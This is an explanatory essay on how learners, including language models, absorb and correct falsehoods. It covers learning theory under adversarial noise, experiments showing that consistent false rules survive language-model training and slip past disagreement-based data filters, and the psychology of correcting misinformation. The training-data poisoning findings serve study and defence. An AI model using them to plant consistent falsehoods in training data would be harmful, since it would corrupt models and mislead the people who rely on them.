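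Having enough examples also doesn't guarantee that a learner can find the best rule. Angluin and Laird showed that the search is NP-complete even for simple rules that require several features to be present together, which means that no known method is fast in every case. For some classes of rules, they avoided this problem by testing each part of a rule separately.

### When somebody chooses the errors

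A propagandist's errors are not random. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, replaced the careless teacher with an adversary who knows the truth and the learner's method. With probability η, the adversary may swap the next example for anything at all. Kearns and Li proved that, for almost any class of rules, no learner can then be sure of getting its error below ε unless

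η < ε/(1 + ε).

For a tolerance of 10%, the limit is 1/11, or about 9.1%. Above that limit, neither more examples nor a cleverer method helps. Random mistakes prevent learning only when they reach 50%.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short version of the proof, which carries over easily to a school. Suppose that 10% of honest lessons concern the war and the rest concern other things. A pupil has to work out which of two accounts of the war is true. An adversary replaces one lesson in eleven, on average, with a lesson that teaches the false account. Out of every eleven lessons, nine are then about other things, one gives the true account and one gives the false account. If the false account were true and the adversary taught the other one, the pupil would receive exactly the same mixture, so she cannot tell which account is true however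 many lessons she studies.

Most of the adversary's power in this example comes from choosing the subject of the lesson. Diochnos also considers a weaker adversary, who gets the same random opportunities but can change only the answer attached to an example. The learner can cope with this adversary at any rate below one half, just as it can with random noise. So a ministry does more damage by adding lessons, films and holidays about one war than by slipping the same number of falsehoods into whatever lesson comes next. An attacker who can pick which existing lessons to corrupt is also dangerous. Diochnos calls this poisoning rather than noise, and gives an example in which a fairly small number of corrupted examples ruins the learner's conclusion.

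The same pattern holds in several mathematical models of adversarial error. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), even the best possible learner in these models essentially cannot get its error rate below the share of corrupted examples. These are worst-case results, and they assume that the learner has only the examples it is given, so a learner that can also consult other sources, such as an archive, is in a better position.

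### Five reports, or one report five times

The same contrast shows up when a learner weighs reports about a single claim. Suppose a pupil thinks there is a 1% chance that her own country started the war, which is odds of 1 to 99. She then reads five reports that it did. Each report is three times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false, and the five authors worked independently. She multiplies her odds by three for each report:

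new odds = (1/99) × 3⁵ = 243/99 ≈ 2.45

Her probability has gone from 1% to about 71%. None of the reports was strong evidence, and the first one alone would have moved her only to about 3%.

If the five reports are copies of one article, she should multiply by three only once and stay at 3%. She probably doesn't know whether they are copies, and even a slight suspicion that they are matters a great deal. Suppose an independent author makes the claim 60% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that four of the reports copied the first, all five together bring her to about 27% instead of 71%. With a 10% chance of copying, they bring her to 6%. If the claim is false, five independent authors would all make it only once in 3,125 cases, so when five reports agree on something she thought very unlikely, copying is a serious rival explanation.

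Waight and colleagues found copies of Chinese state media across the web, mostly with no sign of where the wording came from. A reader who counts these copies as independent sources will be far too confident in their claims, but a reader who suspects all agreement will be slow to accept the truth when independent sources report it.

No amount of evidence can overcome a prior probability of zero. If the pupil is certain that her country could not have started the war, her odds that it did are zero, and multiplying them by 243 still gives zero. If she began at odds of one in a million instead, thirteen independent reports of the same strength would take her past even odds. In Angluin and Laird's setting, a prior of zero corresponds to a list of rules that leaves out the correct one. The official would then choose the least bad of the wrong rules and might never notice that the correct one was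 missing.

The calculation also fails if someone has taught the pupil that such reports carry no weight. Each report then multiplies her odds by one, as with evidential preemption, and she stays at 1%. Her teacher could also convince her that foreign authors attack her country mainly when it is innocent. If she thinks each report is three times more likely when the claim is false, the five true reports lower her probability to about 1 in 24,000, even though she makes no mistake in her reasoning.

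More reports of the same kind can't fix this. But she could check the foreign authors on something she can see for herself, such as their descriptions of her own town, and revise her view of them before reconsidering the war.

### Random and consistent errors in a model's training text

Krestnikov's experiment that gave models a correct and a wrong solution to each problem also tests whether language models separate truth from error as this theory would suggest. His models were small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and the 5,000 problems covered arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, and a random error might give 2x + 11. One of the consistent false rules was a(b + c) = ab + c.

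Researchers usually measure a model's preference by comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution. Krestnikov shows that this can be badly misleading. In his text, an error could take 12 different forms on average. Imagine a model that gives half its probability to the correct solution and divides the other half evenly among 12 wrong ones. It doesn't favour the truth over error at all, yet the correct solution beats any single wrong one by 12 to 1. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the wrong solutions that his error generator could have produced:

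share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong solutions)

On this measure, the model with 86 million weights reached 59.0% against random errors, where copying frequencies would give 50%. A second set of problems, built differently, gave 59.4%. Comparing the correct solution with the single error in the text gives 77.6% on the same model, and the correct solution wins 87.4% of such pairs. The real preference for the correct solution is therefore much smaller than the usual measures suggest.

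Smaller models gave the correct solution a share of 18.6% to 44.1% against random errors. These low shares don't show a preference for falsehood, because very small models spread probability over solutions they have never seen. Even after training on related problems without errors, the smallest model gave the correct solution a share of only 64.1%.

The preference for truth disappeared when the errors followed one consistent rule, and making the models bigger did not change this. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, the preference for the correct solution was about 55 to 57% against random errors and about 50% against errors that followed a consistent rule.

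When the errors were random, a model could give correct solutions more often than they appeared in its training data, even when errors outnumbered them. With four random errors for each correct solution, a model that copied the frequencies would give the correct one 20% of the time, and the 86-million-weight model did so 36.1% of the time. When the errors followed a consistent rule, the model preferred whichever system was more frequent. It preferred the false system in 72% of pairs when that system made up 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it made up 80%.

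These results fit the theory of noisy examples fairly well. If a question has only two possible answers, every mistake gives the same wrong answer, and when half the examples are wrong, they favour neither answer. If there are many possible wrong answers, random mistakes are spread among them and the truth remains the most common single answer. If the mistakes follow a consistent false rule, they again all support one wrong answer. Krestnikov found the same with ordinary prose. He replaced names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mixture of true and altered paragraphs preferred the true one in only 46 to 49% of pairs.

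Only one consistent false rule lost to the truth. It added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. The correct solution had a share of 55.6% against this rule in the 86-million-weight model and 62.6% in the smallest. The false product may fit badly with the correct steps around it, but Krestnikov has no measurements that explain the result. It is therefore still unclear which consistent falsehoods a model will fail to filter out.

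### Does compression explain the preference for truth?

Krestnikov first thought that compression explained his results. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, since predictable text needs fewer bits. Correct mathematics follows a few compact rules, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one at a time. A consistent false rule is about as compact as a true one. On this view, training favours whichever system is more compact, so it favours the truth only when the truth is simpler than the falsehood.

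He designed two experiments to test this, and neither supported it. In the first, the text used several false rules and picked one at random for each problem, which should have made the false system harder to compress. Going from one false rule to two raised the percentage of pairs in which the correct solution won from 47% to 79%, and an early version of the paper treated this as its main evidence. But the correct solution's share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, and with ten rules it fell to 38.7%. The extra rules had only spread the probability of wrong solutions across more of them.

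The second experiment used a single false rule that required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. If compression were responsible, the model should have favoured the truth more as the rule got longer. At 86 million weights, the truth's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against the one wrong solution in the text, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against all possible wrong solutions. Krestnikov withdrew the claim, which had rested on the faulty first measure, and now offers compression only as the idea that motivated the work.

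A third experiment points towards predictability instead. The set of possible wrong solutions stayed the same, and only the method of choosing among them changed. When the choice was unpredictable, the correct solution kept a share of about 55 to 57% in the larger models. When the choice depended on one visible digit, a pattern that a model could learn, the share fell to about 43 to 45%. Even then, the correct solution was more probable than the wrong one selected by the digit, by roughly 65 to 35 in one model. The low share might mean that the model had shifted towards the false system, or only that it had become less sure of the correct answer, and the saved results aren't enough to tell which.

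Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, but the experiments give reason to doubt that training on enough text will remove a well-organised falsehood. They also suggest that a developer who filters training data by looking for disagreements between documents would miss errors that are consistent across them.

### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

Krestnikov's text did not show who had written each solution. Real documents contain many signs of their origin, and a learner who knows which authors are usually right can discount a falsehood even if it is perfectly consistent. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) describes an earlier experiment that tested whether a model learns this kind of trust from ordinary training.

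In one experiment, researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights in two stages. The first stage contained questions and answers about the strings, along with "definitions" that each combined a tag, a string and a name, for instance to state that "xyz" is Cleopatra. The answers always matched the definitions with one tag, so the answer to a question about what xyz did was "queen". They never matched the definitions with the other tag, so the answers about a string defined as Socrates might describe somebody who lived in the United Kingdom. The tags were also random strings, so pretraining gave the model no information about which one was reliable.

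The second stage contained only new definitions, with no questions or answers, and nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the two tags differently. When the researchers then asked about the new strings, the model still did better on those whose definitions carried the reliable tag. It had apparently absorbed those definitions more fully, though it had learned to predict the text of both kinds equally well. The difference was small but held up across 20 repetitions, and it was larger when the researchers asked only for the name behind a string.

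The model could also absorb a source's errors because the source was usually right. In a variation, definitions with the reliable tag were true for 95% of the people, and those with the unreliable tag were false for 95%. The model absorbed the false definitions with the reliable tag more than the true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the questions and answers in the same training text contradicted those false definitions and supported the true ones. When the tags were unrelated to accuracy, which definitions the model absorbed depended on the answers instead. Similarly, readers of a newspaper that is nearly always right have little reason to doubt its rare falsehoods.

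One result is hard to reconcile with the idea of learned trust. When the researchers added definitions with a new tag in the second stage, the model identified the people those strings stood for more accurately than the people the reliable tag's strings stood for. The researchers could not explain this, and it did not happen when they combined the two stages into one. The effect also depended on the name coming last in the definition. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and was stronger in larger models.

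Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two explanations. First, training on a reliable definition may come to change the weights in much the same direction as training on the matching answers, so that learning the definition also improves the answers. When they measured these directions, they found closer agreement for definitions with the reliable tag. Second, the model might store the two kinds of definition differently and retrieve one kind more often. But a linear probe could not identify from the model's activity which tag had introduced a string, so the model is probably not using the tag when it answers. The researchers regard the cause as unsettled. They worked only with artificial data, so it remains to be shown whether a model learns in this way to rely on an encyclopedia more than on an anonymous forum.

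Trust works differently when the source appears in the prompt, because the model can then compare the source's record directly with its claims. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes recent work in which models learned from past answers how far to trust each informant. It also draws on a distinction by Ashkinaze and colleagues between misjudging a source's reliability and judging it correctly but failing to use that judgement.

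The second failure seems to be common. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models, Gemma and Qwen, answered multiple-choice questions after being given a hint and told how often its source was right. A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing among four options, so its hint should change nothing. A hint from a source that is right 0% of the time should make a model less likely to choose the hinted answer. Both models still moved substantially towards the hinted answer in both cases. Warning a model that a source is unreliable may therefore not protect it from the source's claims.

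### Truthful and untruthful "personas"

A model could also learn that some kinds of writer tend to be right. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) calls this the persona hypothesis. No single author is right about everything, but accurate authors may share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. If so, a model can group them into a truthful "persona". It would then infer whether a new text's author fits that persona and continue the text accordingly. This would explain how a model could distinguish truth from falsehood when nobody had labelled its training text as true or false.

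The hypothesis predicts that a model picks a persona before it answers. Joshi and colleagues gave Alpaca, an early chatbot, questions from TruthfulQA, the test built around popular errors. They used a linear probe to predict whether each answer would be truthful, based only on the model's activity while it read the question. The probe scored about 65% on a standard measure of accuracy, only modestly better than guessing.

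The hypothesis also predicts that truthfulness will spread from one subject to another. The researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on unrelated ones. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Fine-tuning on false answers cut the share to 10% according to the automatic judge. Training on ordinary quiz questions did not help, so the model had not simply become better at answering questions.

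Part of the improvement has a simpler explanation. Many TruthfulQA questions assume something false, and as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, "no" is often the correct answer. A model could therefore score well by learning to contradict the question. Joshi and colleagues also tried a separate set of common misconceptions, where truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. False fine-tuning lowered it to 31%, so untruthfulness clearly spread to new questions, but truthfulness may not have.

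To test whether the training text was responsible, the researchers created artificial text made of arithmetic equations. Each symbol had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and several invented authors wrote equations with the symbols. In one version, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others almost never did. In the other, each author was right about some symbols and wrong about others, with little overlap between authors. The researchers then checked how a small model predicted an author would use a symbol that had not appeared in that author's equations.

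In the first version, the model predicted that truthful authors would stay truthful and untruthful ones would stay untruthful. The second version had no such pattern to learn. There, the model predicted that even the most truthful new author would be wrong about the new symbol, because the most similar author in the training text had been wrong about it. Both versions included the true meaning of every symbol, but only the first had a group of authors who were right about all of them.

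A model that gives false answers may still have access to true ones. In this world, just before the model completed an equation, probes could read both the true and the false answer from its activity, whichever kind of author it was imitating. They found the true answer in at least 92% of cases and the false one in at least 79%, compared with less than 50% for an unrelated calculation. The model seems to have worked out both answers before selecting one. This was a tiny network that had seen both meanings many times, so the finding may not carry over to a large model and a complicated subject.

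Later work supports parts of the persona hypothesis but shows that it can't explain every result. Krestnikov's correct and incorrect solutions had the same format and no named authors, so a persona is unlikely to account for the 59% share. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2025) describes a one-layer model trained on text in which true statements tend to appear next to other true statements, and false ones next to false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later developed an internal direction that separated true from false, because a text's accuracy so far helped predict what came next. This can happen without a group of authors who share a style, as long as each text is consistently accurate or inaccurate.

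A model may group authors by how they write rather than by whether they are right. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained models on conflicting claims and found that the models favoured claims in formal texts with few spelling mistakes. The preference seemed to arise because such texts agreed with most of the other training data, and the researchers could create new preferences or erase old ones by changing which features appeared in the texts that agreed. A propagandist could exploit this by writing well, getting the ordinary facts right and lying only about the war.

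## How well do people correct a single false claim?

Someone who has learned a falsehood often hears from a teacher, a newspaper or a friend that it is false. Psychologists have studied these corrections for about fifty years, mostly by testing students on invented stories and trivia. Corrections usually help, but many people keep using the false claim in their reasoning even when they remember the correction.

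### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

Descartes thought that people first understand a claim and then accept or reject it. Spinoza thought that understanding a claim includes accepting it, and that rejecting it takes further effort. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) compared these views to two ways of labelling library books. Descartes' librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on non-fiction, so an untagged book is one nobody has read yet. Spinoza's librarian tags only the fiction, which saves work, but a new novel looks like non-fiction until somebody reads it.

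Spinoza's and Descartes's views both predict that people will tell true claims from false ones correctly if nothing interrupts them. Their predictions differ only when something does. If Spinoza was right, an interruption should lead people to take false claims for true ones, but not the reverse. If Descartes was right, it should affect true and false claims alike.

Gilbert and colleagues showed 35 students statements about invented words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", and told them the words were Hopi. The word "true" or "false" then appeared on the screen. Sometimes a tone sounded just afterwards, and the students had to press a button quickly. In a later test, they correctly identified 55% of the true statements when they had not been interrupted and 58% when they had. For false statements, the figure fell from 55% to 35%, as Spinoza's view predicts. But the result rests on few answers,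 because each student saw only two interrupted false statements.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), then tested whether such errors affect decisions. Participants read crime reports in which text colour marked the false statements, then recommended a prison sentence of up to 20 years. The false statements made the crime look worse in some reports and more excusable in others. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the figures in *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* (2007). Participants who also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers recommended an average of 11.15 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 5.83 years when they excused it. Participants without this distraction averaged 7.03 and 6.03 years. In another experiment, time pressure had a similar effect on how much people liked a student they had read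 falsehoods about.

Later critics objected to the choice of statements. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells you nothing about what a twyrin is, whereas learning that somebody does not own a television tells you something about that person. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not: On the Possibility of Suspending Belief*, used both kinds of statement with 20 students. Interruptions made the students misremember false statements as true only when the falsity was uninformative. In a second experiment, students recognised words related to a statement faster if they knew it was true than if they did not yet know whether it was true. If they had believed every statement as they read it, there should have been no difference.

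When Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment in *Plausibility matters*, they found no bias towards judging implausible statements true. People seemed to treat these statements as false from the start. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008) similarly concluded in *You don't have to believe everything you read* that background knowledge lets readers check a claim quickly and with little effort.

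Memory for labels is also hard to measure, because someone who remembers a claim but has forgotten its label has to guess, and a count of correct answers mixes guesses with memories. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, noted that many experiments offer only the answers "true" and "false", and found that the bias towards truth shrank when people could also say they were unsure. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, showed 208 people claims about invented products, most with a badge marking them as true or false, and used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. People who recognised a claim remembered "true" and "false" badges about equally well, with estimated probabilities of 62% and 66% in one group and 61% and 57% in the other. This fits Descartes' librarian, who tags both kinds of book. But nobody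 distracted these participants, so the study doesn't show how well people reject a claim while busy.

The evidence is mixed. In *Processing of veracity cues* (2025), people who read coherent stories still mistook false details for true ones more often than the reverse. But the strict claim that people believe everything they understand is probably wrong. It seems more likely that a distracted person can end up believing a falsehood if it is plausible and its denial doesn't supply the correct answer. Many school facts are like this. For example, a pupil told only that humans don't have 48 chromosomes still doesn't know how many they have.

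### Why repetition makes a claim seem true

People tend to rate a claim as truer if they have encountered it before, even if the first encounter gave them no reason to believe it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In an early experiment described in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, Hasher and colleagues had people judge statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", and tested them again two and four weeks later. People rated repeated statements as more valid than new ones, whether or not the statements were true.

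The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. This is often reasonable, because someone who reads good newspapers and has honest friends will hear true claims more often than false ones. The habit misleads people when an advertiser or a ministry repeats a falsehood on purpose.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies with weak results, which seem to be missing from the literature, it estimated that repeating a statement raises its truth rating by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement scores higher than about 64% of new ones. In *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021), repeated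 statements averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale and new ones 4.14. The effect shrank over a month but did not disappear. More repetitions increase the effect, but *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), which showed some statements up to 27 times, found that the second encounter made the largest difference.

Repeating a false claim can make it seem truer even to people who know the truth. In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues gave students false statements, such as that a sari is the short, pleated skirt worn by Scots. Students who knew the right answer still rated such a statement as truer if they had read it earlier, though a higher rating doesn't mean that they came to believe it. The effect also appears with beliefs that people care about. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024)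 found that repetition made climate-sceptical claims seem truer even to people who accepted climate science.

A higher rating might reflect only a feeling of familiarity and have few consequences. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) tested statements that people had never seen but that followed from, or contradicted, ones they had. For example, participants might read that no American astronauts had died since the 1986 Challenger explosion, and later judge whether the shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. Familiarity can't explain why reading one sentence would make a different one seem less true. Across three experiments with 1,020 participants, the earlier statements affected ratings of the new ones. So mere exposure can influence what people infer, which is part of what it means to believe something.

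Repetition has less effect on belief when people judge whether each statement is true as they first read it. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.10 in that case, which is too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 0.47 when people read the statements passively. General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference. Telling people that a specific statement was false reversed the effect on average, so that repeated falsehoods seemed less true than new statements. Feedback given some time after the statement worked best, and short labels had no reliable effect, but each of these two findings rests on only a handful of results.

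Judging whether a claim is true helps only if the reader knows enough to judge it. Nadia Brashier and colleagues found in 2020 that focusing on accuracy early protected people when they already knew something that contradicted the claim. So a pupil who asks "Is that true?" about everything she reads will be better protected against false claims about geography she knows well than about the history of a country she knows nothing about.

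### What a correction leaves behind

In an experiment published in 1994 by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read short messages about the investigation of a warehouse fire. One message suggested that a short circuit in a closet had started the fire. One group then read that the closet had held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. A later message corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. The control group read straight away that the closet was empty and never read about the paint or cylinders.

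Both groups remembered the story equally well, but people who had read about the paint referred to it much more often when explaining the fire, even though the correction was clear. The difference was 1.52 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Johnson and Seifert called this reliance on a corrected claim the continued influence effect.

The true effect is probably smaller. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. They asked six questions, such as where the explosions had probably happened, and participants divided ten points among four possible answers to each. People who had read the falsehood and its correction gave 21.7 of the 60 points to answers that fitted the paint story, compared with 15.8 in the control group. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations,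 but with so few participants the true value could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29. The control group's score also shows that some of these answers are plausible even to people who haven't read the falsehood.

Connor Desai and Reimers (2019), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, note that misinformation can affect reasoning even in people who demonstrably remember the correction. These people can identify and state the truth when asked, but still rely on the falsehood when explaining something else. This resembles how the language model used a false law of gravity in its calculations but rejected that law when asked to criticise it.

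Several research teams have combined the results of many experiments to estimate how much a correction achieves:

- Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy (2018) covered 65 studies with 23,604 participants and found a moderate effect of corrections on belief, a correlation of 0.35. It was 0.48 for falsehoods invented for the experiment but only 0.14 for real ones.
- Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) measured what remained of the falsehood's influence after a correction. In 32 studies with 6,527 participants, this was a correlation of just 0.05.
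- Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues (2017) found that corrections had a large effect, more than one standard deviation, but that the remaining influence was also large, at 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations.

The last two estimates of the remaining influence are far apart, since a correlation of 0.05 amounts to about a tenth of a standard deviation. The teams chose different experiments, and results vary widely with the material. It is safer to conclude that corrections usually work but often leave some influence behind than to rely on any single figure. The gap between 0.48 and 0.14 also suggests that correction is harder outside the laboratory than in it.

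How much of a false claim's influence remains after a correction depends partly on how strong that influence was to begin with. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections reduced the influence of favourable and unfavourable misinformation by about the same amount. That was enough to undo the effect of the favourable misinformation but not the unfavourable, which had influenced people more at the start.

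### Why it helps to say what really happened

A bare denial may work poorly because it leaves a story without a cause. Readers who learn that paint did not cause the warehouse explosions have no other explanation for them, and may prefer a false cause to none. Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021) describe this as one explanation of the problem in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*. It predicts that people will drop the falsehood more readily if they are given another cause, and they do. Johnson and Seifert found that the paint lost its influence when a later message pointed to arson instead, but most later researchers have found that an alternative weakens the influence of the falsehood without removing it.

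Other psychologists put more emphasis on memory. The old claim stays in memory and comes to mind automatically when something reminds the reader of it, so the reader has to retrieve the correction too in order to resist it. On this account, repeating the correction should help by making it easier to retrieve. The explanations are compatible, since a good alternative fills the gap in the story and is also easier to remember than "not paint".

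The chromosome error is easy to correct because the correction includes the new number, 46. A pupil who learns only that the school's account of the war was false is in a worse position, because she still has to explain the ruined towns and the border and may have no other account.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. Whatever the students answered, the experimenters told some that they had got 24 out of 25 right and others that they had got only 10. They then admitted that the scores were invented. Students given the high score still rated their own ability at the task higher than students given the low score did. Observers who had watched the session and heard the admission made the same mistake about the students.

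This is called belief perseverance. It is stranger than the continued influence of the paint, because the students knew that the experimenters had made up the only evidence they had about their ability. They had probably found their own reasons for the result. A student with a high score might have remembered being a good judge of character, and that memory was just as convincing after the score turned out to be fake.

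A later experiment supports this explanation. Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave people case histories of two firefighters. Some people read cases suggesting that risk-takers make better firefighters, and others read cases suggesting that they make worse ones. Many participants kept the belief even after the experimenters revealed that they had invented the cases, and it survived more strongly in those who had written an explanation of why it might be true. A history teacher who sets an essay on why the neighbouring country wanted war may therefore do more lasting damage than one who dictates the same claim, because the pupils will have arguments for it that do not depend on the textbook.

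When Ross and colleagues explained to the students how impressions can outlast the evidence for them, most of the students' mistaken views of themselves disappeared. Anderson later found that asking people to explain why the opposite might be true also helped.

### Do corrections backfire?

In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a case in which a correction strengthened the false belief it was meant to correct. American conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to believe that it had. Many journalists took this as a general truth about political argument. If corrections generally had this effect, teachers and journalists would often do better to leave false claims uncorrected.

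Other researchers have struggled to replicate the backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 participants and found none that reliably backfired, even though they had chosen divisive issues where backfiring seemed most likely. Nyhan and Reifler themselves joined Wood and Porter to test corrections of claims by Donald Trump. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but their opinion of him hardly changed. So people may accept a correction without drawing the conclusion the corrector hoped for, and anyone who looks only at their political loyalties could wrongly think the correction failed.

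A correction might also backfire by making the false claim more familiar. A newspaper that debunks a rumour has to repeat it, and some readers won't have heard it before. A version of the warehouse experiment run by Connor Desai and Reimers gives some reason to worry about this. Its control group read only the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had been empty. These people mentioned the paint and gas as often as the group that had read the original falsehood.

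However, the control group's answers don't show that the correction did harm, because nobody measured how people would have answered without it. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) reports experiments that included this comparison. In one of them, people who read a correction of an unfamiliar claim believed the claim less in a delayed test than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction. When participants had to do another task while reading, the correction neither helped nor did harm.

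Corrections may still backfire in some cases, for instance among pupils who have learned to distrust foreign historians. But this is rare enough in experiments that fear of it is a poor reason to leave a falsehood uncorrected.

### When correction works best

When people are shown the correct answers after a quiz, they are usually more likely to correct the errors they made with high confidence than those they made with low confidence. Psychologists call this hypercorrection. Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe found the effect in 2001 by asking people general knowledge questions, having them rate their confidence in each answer, showing them the correct answers, and testing them again later.

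Surprise seems to be part of the reason. Someone who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia will pay attention on hearing that it is Canberra, while someone who was only guessing may barely notice. Prior knowledge probably helps as well. People tend to be confident about subjects they know something about, so someone who is sure of Sydney may already have heard of Canberra and only need to learn that it is the capital.

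These participants accepted that the experimenter knew the answers, and they lost nothing by being wrong about Australia. Hypercorrection therefore shows that confidence alone doesn't necessarily prevent correction. It is much less clear that the effect would help someone whose friends and family share the error, or who has reason to distrust the person correcting it.

Teachers can produce some of the same surprise by naming the error before they explain the truth. Researchers call a text that does this a refutation text. One might read: "Many people think that summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the Sun. This is wrong. The Earth is farthest from the Sun in July, and the northern summer is hot because the Northern Hemisphere is tilted towards the Sun." An ordinary textbook would give only the correct explanation. In 2022, Noah Schroeder and Aurelia Kucera combined 44 comparisons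 covering 3,869 learners and found that refutation texts improved learning by about 0.41 standard deviations compared with other materials.

Refutation texts probably help because the reader has both ideas in mind at once. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* describes a theory of knowledge revision in which readers can connect new information with an old belief only when both are active in mind together. The new explanation then competes with the old one. A pupil who reads only about the tilt of the Earth may never make that connection. Refutation texts also supply an alternative explanation, which a bare denial of the paint story did not.

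### Is the old belief erased or overruled?

A person who gives the right answer might have lost the old belief, or might still hold it and suppress it each time. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel used response times to try to tell these cases apart, first in *Ghosts of Theories Past* (2011) and then in a 2012 paper. According to Scientific American, their test had 150 college students judge 200 statements from subjects such as astronomy, evolution and genetics.

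Science and children's early intuitions agree on some statements, such as "the Moon goes round the Earth". Other statements have a similar form, but science contradicts the intuition. For example, children see the Sun cross the sky and assume that it moves round the Earth. In all ten subject areas tested, students answered more slowly and made more mistakes when science and intuition disagreed. They had learned the science many years earlier, but the intuition still seemed to interfere. Shtulman concluded that scientific knowledge serves to "mask, rather than replace, one's initial intuitions", as quoted in Occidental College's *science fact or fiction*.

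Knowing the correct answer for longer doesn't seem to remove the delay. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, compared 104 younger adults with 48 older adults (average age 65). The older adults were as accurate as the younger ones, but conflict between science and intuition slowed them down more. Expertise doesn't remove the delay either. Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill found in 2009 that even biology professors were slower to classify plants than animals as living things.

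Slow answers alone don't prove that an old belief has survived. Shtulman and Young, in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, give the example that people take longer to agree that bubbles have weight than that bricks do. The delay might come from an old theory that light things weigh nothing, but people also have far more experience of feeling the weight of bricks than of bubbles. Matching the statements closely reduces this problem but can't eliminate it. Everyday experience also keeps renewing many of these intuitions, such as the idea that the Sun moves, but it doesn't reinforce a taught falsehood such as the claim that humans have 48 chromosomes.

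Better evidence comes from errors that return after being corrected. Andrew Butler, Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh tested people again a week after correcting their quiz answers. People were still more likely to have corrected their confident errors than their hesitant ones. But when they had forgotten the correct answer, they were more likely to repeat the old error if they had been confident in it. This means the correction had not erased the errors they repeated.

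Correcting a single false claim seems to override the old belief more often than it erases it. Learners have to recall the new answer quickly enough to use it instead of the old one, which is harder when they are tired, distracted or out of practice. This is a reason to repeat a correction after some weeks, and to have learners use the new fact in a problem as well as recite it. Erasing the old belief wouldn't necessarily be better, since a learner who has forgotten the old lesson can't notice that it was wrong.

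## What happens to beliefs taught through years of false schooling?

In most laboratory studies of correction, people read the false claim only minutes or days earlier. A government that controls the schools can repeat a claim for ten years, in several subjects, and examine pupils on it. Researchers cannot randomly assign children to such schools, so most of the evidence comes from comparing people who were at school in different years or asking them what they remember. These studies also tend to measure attitudes and opinions rather than belief in a specific false claim.

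### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

Nazi schools taught racial ideology in nearly every subject. *Taught to hate* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) quotes a mathematics exercise that called Jews "aliens in Germany", gave their number as 499,682 in a population of 66,060,000, and asked for the percentage of aliens. A pupil could check the answer, 0.76%, but the falsehood was in the exercise's premise that German Jews were foreigners. After school, pupils had to attend the Hitler Youth, whose training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to race.

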